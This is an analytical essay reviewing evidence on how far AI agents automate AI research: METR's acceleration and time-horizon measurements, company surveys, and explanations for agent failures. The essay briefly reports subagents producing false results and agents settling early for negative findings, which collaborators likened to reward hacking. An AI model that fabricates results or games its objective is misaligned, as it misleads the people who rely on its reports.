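Anthropic's "open-ended" tasks also differ from the research in the shadow evaluations. The company uses the term for problems without a clear specification, where the engineer doesn't know what the answer looks like. In its example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude tested one setting after another until it found the debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours, when it would normally take two to three days. The cause was unknown at first, but the goal was clear and Claude could learn from the result of each test.

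The published figures are less informative about who chooses the research. OpenAI reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produce, but text length is a poor measure of planning because a decision to abandon a project takes one sentence, while the project's code may take thousands of lines. OpenAI's statement that people still set priorities and judge which ideas to pursue is better evidence. Anthropic's 26% is the share of work that Claude leads, but it doesn't show whether that work includes the most important decisions.

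Both companies benefit from appearing to lead the field, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. High figures also support the companies' political arguments. OpenAI used its post to call for compulsory tracking of automated research, and Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the index appeared days after Anthropic's chief executive called for a slowdown. However, reporting very rapid automation invites regulation and may trigger a company's own safety commitments, so the companies' interests don't all favour high figures.

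### Twelve times as productive, twice as fast

METR had unusual access to Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI use but is very unsure of that percentage.

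In informal polls, staff said that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR called the polls very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and because one person's gain is not the same as the company's. Under Amdahl's law, the staff's figure and METR's could both be roughly right. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole would go about twice as fast. This calculation is only illustrative because METR measured progress on benchmarks, not the speed of work.

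METR acknowledges that its measure covers easy-to-verify tasks and may overstate the real improvement. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, saying it could help other developers move faster. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check.

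Developers publish a system card with each major model, describing its tests and risks. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the company put its acceleration at 1.5 times or more in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate is higher mainly because it includes unreleased models. An outsider who tests only public models could therefore miss part of the recent progress.

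### What staff say is still missing

Anthropic's employees describe judgement as the main thing their models lack. One says in *When AI builds itself* that people supply the ideas and the models implement and test them about ten times faster than before. Another thinks people are still better at seeing the bigger picture and thinking beyond the immediate task. The company thinks people still have the advantage in picking important problems, deciding which results to believe and recognising when to abandon an approach. These weaknesses in the models closely match the faults that Kirgis and his co-authors found in Claude Opus 4.8's research papers.

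The agreement is useful because Anthropic's staff see many more attempts than the shadow evaluations covered. But the company selected the remarks, which don't include a specific task that a model failed or how often such failures happen. An engineer could build a test from Karpathy's account of DDP, but "the bigger picture" is too vague for that.

Anthropic tried to measure one part of this judgement. It found 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview's better 64% of the time.

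This suggests that newer models are getting better at recognising a poor direction. It doesn't show that they judge better than people, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had made a mistake. A fairer test would also include moments when the researcher had chosen well, and have experts compare the suggestions without knowing which came from a model.

Surveys can also mislead when staff say that a model is weak. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited a staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research with catastrophic results. METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the company's conclusion, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's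 release.

### Length, difficulty and novelty

Very little of this evidence separates unfamiliar work from work that is merely long or hard. Staff in Anthropic's March poll each gave one estimate for all their work, and the median was about four times what they would have produced without AI. The company's session data sort tasks into trivial, routine, substantial and open-ended, which is the closest any of these measures comes to separating routine work from the rest. But these categories don't show whether a task is unfamiliar, since a substantial task may consist of a hundred familiar steps and a trivial one may depend on a rule found in only one company. Anthropic's *Economic Research* reports that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer, but this is also a measure of length rather than novelty.

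Epoch AI has proposed a list of the kinds of work in AI research and suggests asking researchers how much AI helps with each. OpenAI used the list to classify its agents' output. Such a survey would separate deciding what to study from writing code, but it would not separate familiar work from new work, because either activity can involve both.

METR's trials could provide a more direct answer, because participants describe each task before a random draw decides whether they may use AI on it. Participants could also say whether public code already solves something similar, whether the project has unusual rules that affect the task, and whether anyone knows the solution. METR could then compare the time saved on each kind of task, but only if programmers stopped withholding the tasks they most wanted to give to AI.

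A task that is unfamiliar to a programmer is not necessarily difficult for an AI agent. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors in Anthropic's systems a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years, and Anthropic says that people struggle to keep so much unfamiliar code in mind at once.

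## Competing explanations of the failures

In the same month that Claude made its 800 fixes, Karpathy said models still could not simplify one Python file. Neither the length of the two tasks nor their difficulty for a person explains this difference. Engineers and researchers have proposed six main explanations for agents' failures. Several may apply to the same failure, but they lead to different predictions.

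| Explanation | Where agents should fail most | What should help most |
|---|---|---|
| Training concentrates on checkable tasks | Work that no program can grade | A way of scoring such work in training |
| Models fall back on common patterns | Work that departs from usual practice, even if a program can grade it | Training examples of the unusual practice |
| Errors accumulate | Long tasks, at any point in the run | Fewer errors per step, or better recovery |
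| Models do not learn lastingly | Jobs that depend on months of corrections | Further training on each job |
| Models lack judgement | Choosing what to do and when to stop | Somebody else choosing the direction |
| Scaffolds and budgets are at fault | Particular test setups | A better scaffold or more money |

### Automatic practice and familiar material

In a November 2025 post that Willison (2025) reproduced, Karpathy called verifiability the most predictive feature of a task, because models can practise verifiable tasks through reinforcement learning. For this practice, developers must be able to reset the task, run many attempts and reward success automatically. In his account, models improve at other tasks only if skills they learned elsewhere happen to carry over.

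The gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 fits this account. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) compares them on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning problems in which the agent must optimise a result. On four of these problems, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0% to 50% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the problems, but practice on other scored tasks could have produced the gain.

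An automatic check can't be enough, however, since GPT-6 Astra failed on most of Bloom's 68 problems despite having Lean to check its proofs. Karpathy's requirement for many attempts could partly explain these failures, because attempts at such problems are slow and expensive, and training has nothing to strengthen if none of them succeeds.

Karpathy also blamed habit for the agents' mistakes in nanochat, where they kept adding a common component that he had deliberately left out. On this view, what a model was trained on matters more than whether a program can check its output. *Jagged Intelligence*, a page of notes on his ideas, records his claim that GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5 largely because someone at OpenAI had added a lot of chess data. A program could check both models' moves equally well, so if the anecdote is right, verifiability doesn't explain the improvement.

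Habit also explains another of his examples better than verifiability does. Dubach recounts in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that models that excel at code and mathematics can give foolish advice about whether to walk to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is easy to check, since the car has to be there. The models seem to lack training on questions like this one.

Success on unfamiliar tasks counts against the habit explanation. GPT-6 Astra worked out the rules of ARC-AGI-3's private games and proved a conjecture that had been open for 64 years. If defenders called these tasks familiar on the grounds that Astra had trained on similar games and combined known techniques, the explanation would no longer predict which tasks agents will fail.

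Familiar topics can also make a model look more generally capable than it is. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models' horizons fell in 2025, and that the tasks' topics were public. A developer could have raised its models' horizons by training on those topics, even unintentionally.

Researchers could separate the effects of practice and familiarity by inventing a programming language with unusual rules and training two copies of a small open model. One copy would read thousands of programs in the language. The other would get only the manual and practise writing programs, with an automatic test rewarding those that worked. Both would then attempt the same new tasks. If reading helped as much as practice, a lack of examples would explain the original failures. If only practice helped, a lack of rewards would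 be the better explanation.

### A constant risk of failure

Neither explanation directly addresses why success falls as tasks get longer. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed in May 2025 that an agent faces the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, counting the minutes a person would need. One reason to expect this is that a long task may consist of many steps, and failing at any of them ruins the whole. The chance of success then declines like the amount of a radioactive material:

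S(t) = (1/2)^(t/h)

where t is the human time for the task, S(t) the chance of success and h the agent's half-life, which equals its 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work and the same chance for Tuesday's has a 25% chance of completing both. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon:

t = h × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32h

The 99% horizon is about a seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent that completes half of all 70-hour tasks would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about an hour.

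METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which he considered close given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Several long runs don't fit the explanation that errors accumulate. The agents in the shadow evaluations repaired crashing GPU machines and caught their subagents' false results, and Bun's agents cleared about 16,000 compiler errors. Some of the worst decisions also came early, such as the personality agent's choice of method, whereas accumulating errors should cause damage throughout a run.

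### The gap in Claude Mythos Preview's horizons

Results from a newer model can be used to test whether the risk is constant. METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If the risk were constant, the 80% horizon would be 0.32 of that, or at least 5.2 hours. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* (2026), relaying a post by Ethan Mollick, gives the measured figure as 3 hours and 6 minutes, which is at most 0.19 of the 50% horizon. The shortfall isn't limited to Mythos, since the average slope in METR's original tests, reported in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), implies a ratio of about 0.2.

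Differences between tasks could produce this shortfall even if the risk of failure stays constant throughout each task. Suppose half the tasks are hard for the agent, with a half-life of 4 hours, and half are easy, with a half-life of 170 hours. Among 16-hour tasks, the agent completes 6% of the hard ones and 94% of the easy ones, or 50% overall. Among 3-hour tasks, it completes 59% of the hard ones and 99% of the easy ones, or 79% overall. Its 50% horizon is therefore 16 hours, and its 80% horizon is just under 3 hours.

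Tasks of similar length vary widely in difficulty. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis, estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for a model as an average task 4.7 times as long.

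The risk may also really fall as an agent gets further into a task. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which allows for this and can be written as

S(t) = (1/2)^((t/h)^k)

The risk is constant if k is 1 and falls over time if k is below 1. Hamilton found k below 1 for every model, with values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord concluded from this that his constant-risk model was probably wrong. With k at 0.6 and a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the 80% horizon is 2.4 hours. A k of about 0.7 would match the 3.1 hours reported for Mythos.

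However, a low k doesn't show that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Ord had already noted in 2025 that averaging over tasks with different constant risks makes the overall risk appear to fall, because the long tasks an agent completes are mostly ones that suit it. Hamilton's fit gives people a k of 0.37, which he interprets as better error correction, but the human data combine people of different ability, so the same problem applies.

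### What METR's data leave open

METR's fitting method further weakens the test. METR estimates both horizons from one curve, and a few failures on very easy tasks flatten that curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% horizon. To show this, METR altered the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved every task under 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, and its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours, although its results on the longer tasks were unchanged.

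Errors in the human times have a similar effect. If METR underestimates how long a difficult task takes people, an agent's failure on it looks like a failure on a short task. Without correction, the ratio of Opus 4.6's 80% horizon to its 50% horizon is about 0.1. METR's rough correction for these errors raises it to 0.17, still about half the ratio expected if risk were constant. METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

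There are also too few long tasks to measure a model as strong as Mythos reliably. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only five of which have measured human times. None of the tasks takes more than 30 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If Mythos's true 50% horizon were 9.6 hours, an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours would fit constant risk exactly. If the true 50% horizon were 30 hours, the 80% horizon would fall much further short of what constant risk predicts.

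Researchers could avoid these problems by building a long project out of tasks with known success rates. They might choose four one-hour tasks, each of which an agent completes 84% of the time, and start each later task from the previous result. If the risk of failure stayed constant, the agent would complete the whole project about half the time, since 0.84^4 is 0.50. A higher rate would suggest that the agent recovers from mistakes or becomes less likely to fail as it works, while a lower rate would suggest that longer projects add problems, such as losing track of earlier decisions.

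### Learning that lasts

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Karpathy about nanochat, argues that models lack a person's ability to learn on the job. A new employee improves through months of practice and correction, while a model's weights don't change after training unless its developer retrains it. An agent can keep notes, but it has to find and use them. Some of the experts interviewed by AISI also thought that AI could not automate most intellectual work without "continual learning", in which a model keeps improving after release.

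This explanation fits failures that persist after a correction. Karpathy's agents kept adding the same component, and Luna needed a prompt before it applied its own attendance policy. The explanation doesn't account for why an agent makes a mistake the first time.

Critics reply that models can already learn a lot while they work. *Hurtling through 2026* cites Claude Opus 4.7, which finished Pokémon Red in May 2026 after about 112,000 steps over several months. In June, Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which is close to the time a typical ten-year-old would need, according to the post. The comparison is less convincing because these games have many published guides, so the models may already have known much of what a child has to discover.

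Earthborne Rangers is better evidence because the game is obscure. By October, the best models were improving with practice. Their weights did not change between attempts, so notes and context were enough for some learning. These results don't show whether notes would still be enough after a year of corrections in a real job.

AISI mentions larger or better-used context windows and quick ways of adapting a model's weights to a particular job as possible remedies. Comparing the two would also help to show whether agents fail because they lack lasting learning or because their errors accumulate. Researchers could stop an agent halfway through a long job and have an expert correct every fault in its work. One fresh copy would continue with the agent's notes, and another would continue after further training on the record of the first half. Both copies should do well if accumulated errors were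 the problem, but the copy with further training should do much better than the other if the agent needed lasting learning.

### Ideas, judgement or early commitment

Anthropic's staff and the team behind the shadow evaluations both emphasise poor judgement. But *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* reports that its co-authors disagree about whether poor judgement is the right description of what they saw. The alternatives are a lack of creativity and "epistemic lock-in", which means holding on to an early belief for too long. The paper attributes the disagreement to a lack of consensus on what these terms mean.

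Both papers report that the agents' candidate hypotheses resembled the human authors' own initial approaches, so the agents did not lack creativity at the start. Any shortage of ideas appeared later, after those hypotheses had failed.

The evidence for early commitment is mixed. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. But the personality agent spent nine hours of its 24-hour extension testing a new method on three GPUs, and it recorded that the method failed. An agent fully committed to its existing claim would have spent those hours defending it.

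Poor judgement covers the most cases, including the agents' reliance on small datasets and their failure to distinguish fatal criticisms from minor ones. It is also the vaguest explanation, because almost any bad decision can count as poor judgement. When the agents settled early for a negative result, some collaborators compared this to reward hacking, though it fell outside the team's narrower definition.

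Two extra runs, both starting when an agent's last promising idea fails, could distinguish the three explanations. In the first, researchers would give the agent a list of ten possible next steps, including the human authors' approach, without saying which was best. In the second, they would give the experimental results to a fresh copy of the agent that had not seen the original's reasoning or draft. If the agent made progress with the human authors' approach, that would suggest it had lacked only the idea. If the fresh copy changed direction when the original had not, early commitment would be the better explanation. If the agent chose badly from the list and the fresh copy defended the same weak claim, poor judgement would be the most likely cause.

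Poor judgement may itself result from training that focuses on tasks with easily checked results. AISI notes that many strategic decisions take a long time to show results, which makes it hard to tell which action was responsible. Developers therefore can't easily reward good decisions in training. To test this explanation, developers could have experts grade several thousand research decisions, train a model on the grades and then test its decisions in a different field. A large improvement would suggest that the model had mainly lacked a reward for good judgement, while little improvement, if the experts had mostly agreed on the grades, would suggest a deeper limit.

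### Scaffolds and budgets

Karpathy's "skill issue" remark blames whoever set up the agent, and there is good evidence that setups matter. AISI found that raising an agent's compute limit changes which tasks it can solve and how fast the best models appear to improve. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a scaffold's handling of memory can affect results.

The shadow evaluations are the clearest evidence against this explanation. Neither Claude agent ran out of money, and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same faults in a scaffold that made it keep working.

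If an agent fails because its budget is too small, its success rate should still be rising when the money runs out. Testers could check this by giving the agent $300, $1,000 and $3,000 for the same set of tasks. If the results at $1,000 and $3,000 were equal, a little more money probably would not have helped, though a budget a hundred times larger still might.

Testers could measure how much a scaffold contributes by running an old and a new model in both an old and a new scaffold. For example, ARC Prize could run Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 0.50% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, in a scaffold that preserves its reasoning as Astra's did. If Opus 4.6 still scored close to zero, most of the progress since March would have come from better models. A score of 30% would mean that the original test greatly underestimated what Opus 4.6 could do.

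### AISI's list of limitations

AISI classifies the failures in a second way, by the work that is difficult for agents and the qualities they lack. Its full report lists eight limitations, drawn from interviews, a workshop and published research. Its October 2025 summary groups them under six headings. The last column below gives the explanations that best fit each heading.

| AISI's heading | AISI's evidence or reasoning | Closest explanations |
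|---|---|---|
| Tasks that are hard to verify | Developers can't easily reward good performance | Checkable training tasks |
| Tasks that take people a long time | People do better on tasks of more than a few hours | Accumulated errors |
| Complex environments | An agent ran a vending machine without making a profit | Poor judgement, scaffolds |
| Reliability | Models make confident errors, which can compound | Accumulated errors |
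| Adaptability | Models have no natural way to keep learning after release | No lasting learning |
| Original insight | AI-written papers recycle ideas or pursue uninteresting ones | Common patterns, poor judgement |

Only some of the headings identify a cause. An agent may fail in a complex environment, for example, because it can't operate a website, trusts a dishonest customer or forgets a rule. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when testers judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. The drop could come from training on checkable tasks, but it could also occur because automatic tests miss faults that people notice.

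The list has no heading for scaffolds or budgets, although AISI's work on computing limits shows that they can change the results. It may also omit some fundamental barriers, because AISI mainly interviewed experts who expect larger language models to be enough to automate most intellectual work.

The findings describe AI as of September 2025, and some are out of date. Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon is well beyond "a few hours", at least on METR's software tasks. The newly solved Erdős problems also count against any claim that models can't produce original results. AISI suggested essay prizes with human judges as a test of work that is hard to verify. A win would show that a model can do well without an automatic check during the contest, but not whether its developer had trained it using a similar panel of judges.
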